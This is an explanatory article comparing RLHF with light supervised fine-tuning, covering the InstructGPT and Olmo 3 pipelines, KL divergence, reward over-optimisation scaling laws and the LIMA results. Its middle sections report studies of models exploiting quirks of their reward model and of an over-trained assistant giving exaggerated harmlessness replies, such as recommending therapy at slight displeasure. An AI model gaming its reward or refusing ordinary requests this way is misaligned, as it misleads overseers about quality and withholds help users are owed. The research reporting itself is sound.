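# Reinforcement learning from human feedback versus light supervised fine-tuning: which keeps a language model closer to its base, and does it matter?

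## How a base model becomes an assistant, and how its distance from the base is measured

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using trillions of words of web pages, papers and computer code. The result, called the base model, continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn base models into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude through post-training, which covers everything they do to the model after this first phase. In light supervised fine-tuning, a short form of post-training, the model only learns to reproduce about a thousand chosen responses. Longer post-training can use millions of examples and finish with reinforcement learning. The best-known longer method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the model to produce responses that people would prefer.

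Researchers disagree over which method leaves the model closer to its base, and over whether this matters. The debate is muddled because people conflate the amount of training data, how much the model changes and how well it behaves. A thousand examples can change a model a great deal if they are repeated often enough at a high learning rate, and a model that has changed very little may still behave badly.

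### What a base model is

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given any text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Pre-training adjusts the parameters of a language model, written π, to raise the probability of the token that came next at each point in the training text. The resulting base model is a probability distribution over continuations, and a helpful answer is only one kind of continuation.

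Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and an assistant continue the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies the right name, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the 2009 calendar, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built from the same Llama family, names George W. Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Both models had the fact, but they differ in how much probability they give to the short, complete answer.

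### The InstructGPT pipeline

Most later recipes descend from one that OpenAI published in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, in three steps. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement.

The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote responses to 12,725 training prompts, most of them their own and the rest from users of OpenAI's programming interface. The model then trains to reproduce these responses. Its loss on one example is

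loss = −[ log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … ]

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to produce answers, not questions. A token the model already expected adds almost nothing to the loss, while one it gave a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. The training signal is therefore strongest where the demonstration differs from what the model would have written.

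The supervised fine-tuning loss has no term for the base model, so only a low learning rate and early stopping keep the fine-tuned model close to its base. Developers do not always stop early. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 passes over fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, for a total of about 204,000 presentations. The loss on held-out demonstrations stopped improving after the first pass, but they continued because further passes kept raising human ratings.

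In the second step the contractors judged responses instead of writing them. For each of 33,207 prompts they ranked between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model: a language model of 6 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single score r(x, y). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, the loss is

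loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ converts a difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. The scores are a rough guide at best. The contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and reward models correctly predicted about 70 per cent of the choices made by contractors outside their training data.

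The third step is the reinforcement learning, and it needs only prompts, 31,144 of them. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the model's own responses, is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

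Here π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model at the start of this step. The second term is a penalty that grows when the trained model favours responses the reference model would rarely give. Its average is β times the KL divergence between the two models, which the next part explains. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the contractors' preferences, and optimising too hard against it produces responses that score well but that no contractor would have liked.

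The strength of the penalty depends on β. In the distribution that maximises the objective, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If two responses differ by 0.2 in reward, the reward model predicts that people would choose the better one about 55 per cent of the time. At the optimum, however, the odds of the better response against the other rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A finite training run may not get near that optimum, but a β of this size penalises departure from the reference model fairly weakly.

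The training objective for the final InstructGPT models also included a term that rewarded them for continuing to predict ordinary pre-training text. Ouyang and colleagues added it to recover performance lost on standard benchmarks. It also pulls the models towards the base model's training data, though on web text and not on users' prompts.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in May 2023, solves the same penalised problem without using a separate reward model or sampling responses during training. It trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured relative to the reference model's.

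### KL divergence and its two directions

The usual measure of how far one distribution P lies from another, Q, is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under P to its probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each of which is about 1.44 bits.

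Suppose a prompt allows only two continuations. The base model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives 0.5 and 0.5. From base to tuned the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

and from tuned to base it is

0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats

The KL divergence between two models depends on the direction in which it is measured, and the two values can be far apart. If a base model spreads its probability evenly over four answers and the tuned model always gives the same one of them, the divergence from tuned to base is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The divergence from base to tuned is infinite, because the base model sometimes writes answers that the tuned model never would.

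The direction therefore determines which kind of change the divergence mainly captures. Averaging over the tuned model's responses, as the RLHF penalty does, heavily penalizes writing things to which the reference model assigns low probability, but only modestly penalizes dropping things the model used to write. Averaging over the base model's responses does the reverse. Supervised fine-tuning also has a direction, since lowering its loss is equivalent to lowering the divergence from the demonstrations to the model. However, this measures distance to the target, so a low value doesn't show how far the model has moved from its base.

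Divergence also depends on response length, because the divergence over whole responses is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A tuned model that differs from its base by 0.02 nats per token differs by 1 nat over a 50-token response and by 10 nats over a 500-token one. Post-training often changes response length, so the per-response figure can rise just because the model writes longer answers. A per-token average doesn't show this increase, and it can also hide a large shift at a few decisive tokens, such as the first word of a refusal, when the model's predictions at hundreds of others are unchanged.

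For comparing training methods, drift means the difference between a trained model's output distribution and that of the model it started from, on stated prompts. The choice of prompts affects the result. A base model and the assistant made from it may predict nearly the same next word halfway through an encyclopaedia article, but their responses can differ from the first word when the prompt asks for help with a presentation. Chat formatting complicates the comparison because assistants are trained with special markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and a base model may have seen few or none of these. Part of any divergence on formatted prompts therefore comes from the base model's unfamiliarity with the format. A figure of "5 nats" on its own could describe either a large change or a small one.

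### The penalty does not measure distance from the base

In RLHF the reference model is normally the SFT model, so the penalty discourages departure from that model. It does not bound the total distance from the base model, because it does not account for how far SFT had already moved the model from the base.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate supervised model to serve as the reference for the penalty, with two passes over the demonstrations and 10 per cent pre-training text mixed in. The baseline in their human comparisons was a different SFT model, trained for 16 passes.

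The two-continuation example shows how little the distance from the SFT model can reveal about the distance from the base. Suppose the base model gives (0.9, 0.1), as before, and SFT moves it to (0.5, 0.5). One run of reinforcement learning from there ends at (0.1, 0.9), and another ends at (0.9, 0.1). Measured from the trained model to the SFT model, each run has moved 0.37 nats and incurs the same penalty. Yet the second run has returned exactly to the base model, while the first is 1.76 nats away from it. Adding the stages doesn't give the correct distance either. For the first run, SFT contributes 0.51 nats and reinforcement learning 0.37, which makes 0.88, half of the true distance. This can happen because KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so the stages can add up to less than the direct distance.

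The KL figure in an RLHF paper usually measures only how far the model moved in the final stage of training. Measuring its total distance from the base requires comparing the final model with the base directly.

### A long pipeline now

Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, has the most fully documented recent pipeline. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and intermediate checkpoints along with the final models. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, then on 50 or 100 billion more that included long documents. The middle phase deliberately included instructions with answers and examples of step-by-step reasoning. A modern base model may therefore have already trained on a good deal of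 assistant-like text, and some of the distance that post-training used to cover is now covered before post-training begins.

The flagship, Olmo 3 Think, writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Its post-training has three stages.

SFT comes first and uses about 2.25 million examples, more than two thousand times as many as a light recipe. About 72 per cent cover mathematics, science or code. Other language models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers, so SFT pulls the model towards their distributions more than towards contractors' writing. In *Olmo 3*, a post on the release in the Interconnects newsletter, Lambert, who worked on the project, describes both this recipe and the one for the less verbose Olmo 3 Instruct as distilled from leading open and closed models.

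The next stage is DPO on 200,000 pairs of responses. Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred response in each pair from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, without having people compare them. They assumed the larger model's reasoning would generally be better.

The last stage is mainly reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), on roughly 100,000 prompts. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a math problem, a program compares the model's answer with the known one and returns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong; for code, it runs tests. The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight responses are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the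 right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the Olmo procedure discards the group. General chat has no such check, so another language model judges the responses.

| Stage | InstructGPT (2022) | OLMo 2 (2024) | Olmo 3 Think (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 prompts | 939,000 examples | about 2.25 million examples |
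| Preferences | 33,207 prompts, ranked by people, for a reward model | 378,000 examples, DPO | 200,000 pairs from a larger and a smaller model, DPO |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 prompts, scored by the reward model | 29,900 examples, automatic checks | about 100,000 prompts, automatic checks and a model as judge |

The middle column, for the previous generation of the same family, comes from *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025).

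Human feedback, as the term was used in 2022, has almost disappeared from this pipeline. None of the three stages relies on new human comparisons, though people's preferences still reach the model indirectly, through the other models that wrote its training data and judge its chat responses. Arguments about what "RLHF" does to a model may therefore not apply to this kind of assistant, whose reinforcement learning mostly rewards correct answers.

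Ettinger and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from the reinforcement learning stage to allow freer updates. They cite other projects that do the same, and report no instability or over-optimisation as a result. Their algorithm still clips each update, which weakens the incentive to move far from the version of the model that produced the latest batch of responses. That version changes as training proceeds, so clipping does not limit how far the model moves over the whole of training. Only measurement can show whether the finished model stays near its SFT starting point, or near its base.

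Even this long pipeline uses far less text than pre-training. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts 45 billion tokens of post-training data for the whole Olmo 3 family against 5.93 trillion for pre-training, which is less than 1 per cent. Post-training takes a larger share of the computing, because in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own training material. After the first release, the Olmo team continued the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning for 21 more days on 224 graphics processors. This took about 113,000 processor-hours, some 12 per cent of what the main pre-training run had used.

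Commercial laboratories seem to have gone much further with post-training, although the evidence is thin. In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) reproduces a chart by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which post-training and reinforcement learning grow from 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 per cent at the end of 2026. The later quarters are estimates. Lambert also describes 2026 recipes that train many specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then merge them by training a single student model to learn from all of them on responses it writes itself.

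The order of stages also varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the open model Apertus 1.5 8B goes through SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, then a last alignment stage. Olmo 3 has an experimental branch, RL-Zero, that applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT. Both projects released intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can measure how far each stage moved the model. Because RL-Zero starts from the base model, its distance from its starting point is also its distance from the base.

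## The view that long RLHF pipelines pull a model away from its pre-trained distribution

The case against long pipelines begins with the mathematics of reward training and ends with a claim about waste. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Training on a reward concentrates a model's probability on the answers that score highest.
2. Successive stages add up, so the finished model lies further from its base than any one stage suggests.
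3. The movement loses something valuable in the pre-trained distribution.
4. Most of the movement is unnecessary, because a much lighter method would give an equally good assistant.

Different people hold different premises. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue for the first and third in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, but they are criticising reward maximisation without a KL penalty, and they think the penalised version works well. Researchers who study repeated rounds of RLHF take the second as a working assumption. Advocates of light SFT hold the fourth. Lambert rejects it, and recalls that many papers after ChatGPT's release offered limited instruction tuning as an approximation to RLHF. Someone could accept the first three premises and still think that RLHF is worth its drawbacks.

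### The optimum of the penalised objective

A few lines of algebra show why RLHF's penalised objective has the optimum described earlier. For a single prompt, that objective is

Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

with π₀ again the reference model. Write the claimed optimum as

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

in which Z is the sum of π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log( π*(y) / π₀(y) ) + β log Z. Substituting this for r(y) in the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

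β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same identity.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 0. With β = 1, the three weights are 0.5 × e = 1.36, 0.3 × e² = 2.22 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. They sum to 3.78, and dividing each by that sum gives the second row below.

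| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 1.53 | 0.21 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 1.05 |
| β = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

The last row is the limit as β shrinks to zero. With no penalty, the optimal model always gives the top-scoring answer, or some mixture of the top-scoring answers if several tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because the objective would still penalise any probability on a second-best answer.

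So the first premise is correct about the objective, and how far it applies depends on β. But defenders of RLHF can use the same formula to argue that RLHF reweights what the model could already write. The reference probability remains a factor in the optimum, so two answers with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had before training. An answer with zero reference probability stays at zero, whatever its reward.

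In practice this constraint is looser than it sounds, because a language model gives almost every string some tiny probability and exp(r/β) can be enormous. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, one extra point of reward is enough to make an extremely rare answer the usual one.

The KL penalty works best as an anchor when the reward is pass or fail. Every correct answer's probability is then multiplied by the same factor, so training shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones without changing the relative probabilities of the right ones. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on being right. If the reference model is right a quarter of the time, that limit is ln 4, or about 1.39, nats from the reference model, however long training lasts. Korbak and colleagues describe a similar case, a model that must never swear but otherwise behaves as before.

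### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the optimum as Bayesian updating. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence for each answer, and π* is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of B against A are 0.3 to 0.5, or 0.6. With β = 1, the evidence multiplies these odds by e, or 2.72, giving posterior odds of 1.63, which matches the ratio of the optimal probabilities, 0.59 to 0.36. Maximising the penalised objective is the same as minimising KL(π‖π*), so on this interpretation reinforcement learning approximates the posterior.

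On the Bayesian reading, a posterior should differ from its prior when there is good evidence, so drift from the reference model is not in itself an error. But the update should be the right size for the evidence, and RLHF is harder to defend on that standard. Setting β to 0.02 raises the evidence factor to the fiftieth power, as if fifty independent reward models had returned the same scores. Nothing about the quality of contractors' judgements justifies that number. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing such settings.

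The third premise is easier to defend if it covers only the spread of probability over acceptable answers, which is what Korbak and colleagues want to preserve. The base model's whole distribution also includes insults and falsehoods that nobody wants to keep, and they begin from the need to remove them. If a model keeps its spread over acceptable answers, its probabilities can indicate how uncertain it is, and sampling several answers and taking the most common one often beats taking the single most likely answer. Both uses fail if training leaves only one answer.

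### Reward grows with the square root of the distance

The formula describes an endpoint that real training may never reach. The classic measurement of what happens during training comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which covers models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The reward model's score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the model at the start of reinforcement learning.

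This is because, for a small change in a model's probabilities, doubling the change doubles the gain in reward but quadruples the KL divergence. The three-answer example roughly follows this pattern, since its reward gain divided by the square root of the divergence is 0.96 at β = 1 and 0.85 at β = 0.25. Doubling the improvement therefore takes about four times the divergence, so later gains add far more divergence than early gains of the same size.

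Bai and colleagues tentatively suggest that the linear part of the curve might mark where RLHF focuses a model on a subset of its existing behaviours rather than teaching it new skills. They call this distinction subtle and perhaps ill-defined. Their curve also starts from a model they had already tuned to act as a helpful assistant, not from the base model.

Their penalty had very little effect. They set its coefficient to 0.001, and the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A reward difference of 0.1 corresponds to people preferring one answer over the other 52.5 per cent of the time. They say the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary".

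### When a higher reward stops meaning a better answer

Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues trained models that kept giving the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. They concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness. The reward model gave such replies high scores, so training made the models produce them more often.

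Bai and colleagues split their comparison data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a language model against only one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores early in training, but later the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. This suggests that the language model was exploiting quirks of the reward model it was trained against.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true score changes with continued optimisation against an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they treated the scores from InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true ones. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the large model's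 score, which rose at first, peaked, and then fell.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, these formulas fit the gain in true reward:

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (a − b log d)

best-of-n: R(d) = d (a − b d)

In best-of-n, the model writes n answers without further training, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Beyond that point, the model is worse by the true measure than before reinforcement learning began. Larger reward models had a smaller b and so a later peak. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

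The pattern also holds for methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgement of the answers as a proxy for true quality.

Gao and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about using KL divergence to measure damage. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its reference than best-of-n did, both to achieve the same improvement and to reach over-optimisation. Some changes to a model increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A model that is 50 nats from its reference is therefore not necessarily more over-optimised than one that another method has moved 5 nats.

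A 2026 follow-up asks how far a given amount of preference data can justify moving. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified world in which each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward. They prove that with M comparisons and a divergence of at most K nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√ min( log M, K )

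Moving much further than log M nats brings no further gain and risks fitting the reward model's errors. This limit is strict because a logarithm grows slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range in the experiments, raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6. Five hundred times the data therefore supports about twice the divergence and about 1.4 times the gain.

Their experiments treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to approximate it. The square root of log M explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best achievable gain. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates the formula for π*, but did not train any model by reinforcement learning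 or use human labels.

If the result carries over, it partly supports the fourth premise, because much of the roughly 100 nats that an RLHF run may cover can't be improving true quality. But the theorem assumes that comparisons give no information about responses outside the comparison data. Real reward models do generalise to new responses, so the limit of log M nats is probably too strict for them. Both sets of curves also rise before they level off or fall, so the early part of the movement does improve the answers.

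### How drift accumulates across stages

RLHF often runs in rounds. In each one, developers collect new preferences, fit a new reward model and train again. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which each round uses its starting model as the reference model. The penalty for moving away from the reference then restrains drift within each round but doesn't limit the total drift across rounds.

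If every round reaches its optimum with the same reward, the formula for π* multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) each time. After four rounds at β = 1 the factor is exp(4r), the same as after a single round at β = 0.25. In the three-answer example, the four rounds move the model 0.21, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.02 nats, each measured from the round before. These distances add up to 0.40 nats, but the finished model is 1.05 nats from the original reference and gives answer B 97 per cent of the time.

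Adding square roots is more accurate. Gao and colleagues assume that d adds up across rounds, which gives 1.17 in the example, against a true value of 1.03. They also predict that fresh feedback makes it safer to move further from the starting model. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, with a newly trained reward model each time, the final true reward is b × d × log k higher than after a single round covering d. On this reasoning, accumulated drift is acceptable as long as the reward model stays accurate as the language model changes.

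In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter model, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. They ran four rounds and compared ways of starting each one. When each round continued from the last model, divergence from the SFT model compounded, and later rounds started far from it. A run that over-optimised again in its second round never recovered, even with updated reward models. The most reliable method restarted every round from the SFT model and trained it against a reward model fitted to all the preferences so far. The models were very small, and Wolf and colleagues note that restarting limits how much a model can gain from continued training.

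Their result supports the second premise for pipelines in which each stage continues training the previous model. It also shows that accumulation is a design choice. Bai and colleagues had already avoided it in 2022 by training a new model in each round. The premise also depends on the stages pushing the model in the same direction. If one stage rewards long answers and the next rewards short ones, the two factors partly cancel, and the model may finish closer to its base than it was halfway through.

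A recent theoretical result shows that a fixed anchor can fail to preserve what it is meant to preserve. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies coverage, meaning how often a model produces the best available answer. In its example problem, the starting model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Simple reinforcement learning then drives that probability close to zero, even as the average reward rises at every step. A common, fairly good answer can crowd out a rarer, better one because, in this setting, an answer's current probability scales its update.

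A KL penalty towards the starting model does not prevent coverage from collapsing. The penalty has to be weak for the model to improve enough, and a weak penalty starts to constrain the model only after coverage has collapsed. For a simplified class of models, Huang and colleagues prove that a strong penalty avoids the problem if the reference is regularly reset to the latest model. The resets let the model reach the highest reward, so it may end up far from its base, but it keeps access to the base's best answers throughout training. Staying close to the base and preserving what is useful in it are therefore separate aims, which tend to be conflated in the third premise.

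### Penalties in current open recipes

Open recipes handle the KL penalty differently. Huang and colleagues cite Tülu 3 among the projects that use one, and ProRL and DeepSeek's reasoning work among those that reset the reference during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report that GLM-4.5's developers, like Olmo 3's, dropped the penalty, and say that it slows training and may not improve results.

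The open recipe *DAPO* (2025) gives a more basic reason for leaving out the KL penalty. RLHF aims to adjust behaviour without moving far from the initial model, but a model learning to reason at length may have to diverge significantly, so the penalty is unnecessary. DAPO also scores answers with automatic checks, which leaves no learned reward model for over-optimisation to exploit. Critics of drift therefore can't assume that movement away from the base is a side effect of this kind of training. They would have to show that a model can gain the same reasoning ability while staying closer to the base.

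When such training keeps the penalty, it is often weak. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04, from DeepSeek's 2024 work on mathematics, as a typical coefficient. With rewards of 1 and 0, the optimum then multiplies the odds of being right by e²⁵, or about 70 billion. A model that was right once in a million attempts would be right more than 99.99 per cent of the time. The penalty therefore barely restricts accuracy at the optimum, though it still favours keeping the original mix of correct answers. Without a penalty, that mix and a single correct answer given every time would score the same.

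Some practitioners want to keep the model closer to its reference. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a failure it calls reference drift, in which the reward climbs steadily, the divergence from the reference grows without limit, and performance on held-out tasks falls, typically between training steps 100 and 300. It recommends a coefficient of at least 0.001 and, if the reference is meant to protect the base model's abilities, keeping the reference fixed.

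Ackermann and colleagues look at where a model moves during training instead of how far. They argue that reward models tend to be wrong at sharp peaks, where a small change in an answer produces a large jump in score. Their method replaces the KL penalty with one that steers training away from such peaks. In their experiments, this worked better than a KL penalty, both with learned reward models and with a language model judging mathematical answers. Their theory assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens, and a model could still settle on a broad region where the reward is wrong. Still, the results suggest that developers can limit reward exploitation without holding the model near its starting point.

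This evidence does not settle the fourth premise. Over-optimisation shows that developers can train for too long against an imperfect reward, which is a reason to stop earlier. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty affected true reward in much the same way as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. To show that the whole RLHF stage is unnecessary, advocates of light SFT need evidence that a small set of demonstrations can match the gains RLHF makes before true reward peaks.

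## The view that a small set of supervised examples is enough

The best-known attempt to supply that evidence is *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which came from Meta in May 2023. *LIMA* proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pre-training, and alignment, meaning turning a base model into a helpful assistant, teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The paper inferred that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pre-trained model.

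The corollary could be true even if the hypothesis is false. A small set of examples might work because there is little to learn, or because a capable model learns new things quickly. The corollary also doesn't define "enough". Neither claim is about how far the tuned model moves from its base, and a change of style can greatly alter the probabilities of whole responses.

### A thousand examples

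Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 65B on 1,000 prompts paired with responses, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, half of them from its scientific and technical sites. Another 200 were wikiHow articles, 150 came from a Reddit forum for fiction and poetry, and 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the remaining 200 themselves.

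"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" used varied prompts but kept the responses similar in style. It took only top answers with a score of at least 10 from Stack Exchange, and dropped any that were very short, very long or in the first person. The answers written for the paper often acknowledge the question before answering it.

For their main test, Zhou and colleagues used 300 new prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the paper's authors. LIMA and five other models each wrote one response per prompt. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with each other model's and chose either the better one or "neither is significantly better". They preferred LIMA's response or judged it a tie in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 per cent with Google's Bard and 65 per cent with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The researchers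 concluded that the result strongly supported their hypothesis.

### Counting the ties

*MetaAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to counting ties together with wins. The table shows the full results as percentages, with two ways of removing the ties.

| Rival | LIMA better | Neither | Rival better | LIMA better or tied | LIMA's share, ties dropped | LIMA's share, post's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
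| Alpaca 65B | 53 | 21 | 26 | 74 | 67 | 64 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 | 21 | 35 | 65 | 56 | 54 |
| Bard | 33 | 25 | 42 | 58 | 44 | 45 |
| Claude | 24 | 22 | 54 | 46 | 31 | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 18 | 25 | 57 | 43 | 24 | 29 |

The post divides the ties between the two models by estimating which way people probably leaned. It assumes that the strength of people's preferences follows a normal distribution and that they report a tie when their preference is weak. Against GPT-4, this gives LIMA 11 of the 25 percentage points of ties, for a total of 29 per cent.

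The 43 per cent figure is the share of comparisons in which people either preferred LIMA's answer to GPT-4's or found neither significantly better. That is a fair measure for a model trained on 1,000 examples, but it counts ties in LIMA's favour. Counting ties in GPT-4's favour instead, GPT-4 did at least as well as LIMA 82 per cent of the time. When people had a preference, they clearly favoured GPT-4 and Claude over LIMA. LIMA's answers were good enough surprisingly often, but it did not match the best assistants of its time.

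DaVinci003 is the more relevant comparison for the dispute over RLHF, and LIMA beat it by 44 per cent to 35. With one judgement for each of 300 prompts, the 9-point lead has a standard error of about 5, so it could be chance. The two models also had different base models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. The only competing model with the same base as LIMA was Alpaca 65B, which Zhou and colleagues trained on 52,000 examples without reinforcement learning. LIMA's clear win over it is good evidence that a small, careful dataset can beat a large, careless one. Zhou and colleagues would have needed an RLHF version of LLaMA 65B to test whether RLHF is unnecessary.

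The LessWrong post also criticizes Zhou and colleagues for running no standard benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness or ethics. In the comments, one reader replies that human judgement is generally better than most benchmarks, and another that alignment training is very unlikely to raise scores on tests of general knowledge. Both replies are reasonable, but benchmarks would still have helped detect any loss of knowledge from fine-tuning, which a preference test on everyday requests might have missed. The post's other main objection is that RLHF exists to make models safe and consistent, which Zhou and colleagues tested on only 30 prompts.

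### Diversity, quality and quantity

To find out why so few examples worked, Zhou and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers filtered for quality scored higher than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Training on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers lowered the score by about half a point. Using up to sixteen times as much filtered data did not improve it. They concluded that varied prompts and good responses help, while quantity alone might not.

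The comparison with wikiHow is imperfect, as the paper acknowledges, because the two sources differ in more than variety. A bigger problem is that the top grade on the grading scale differs from the one below mainly in layout, such as headings, bullet points and numbered lists. Once a model writes complete, detailed answers, further gains in accuracy may barely affect its grade. The plateau is therefore better evidence about style than about skill. The extra data also came from the same source as the rest, so the experiment could not show whether adding new kinds of task would help.

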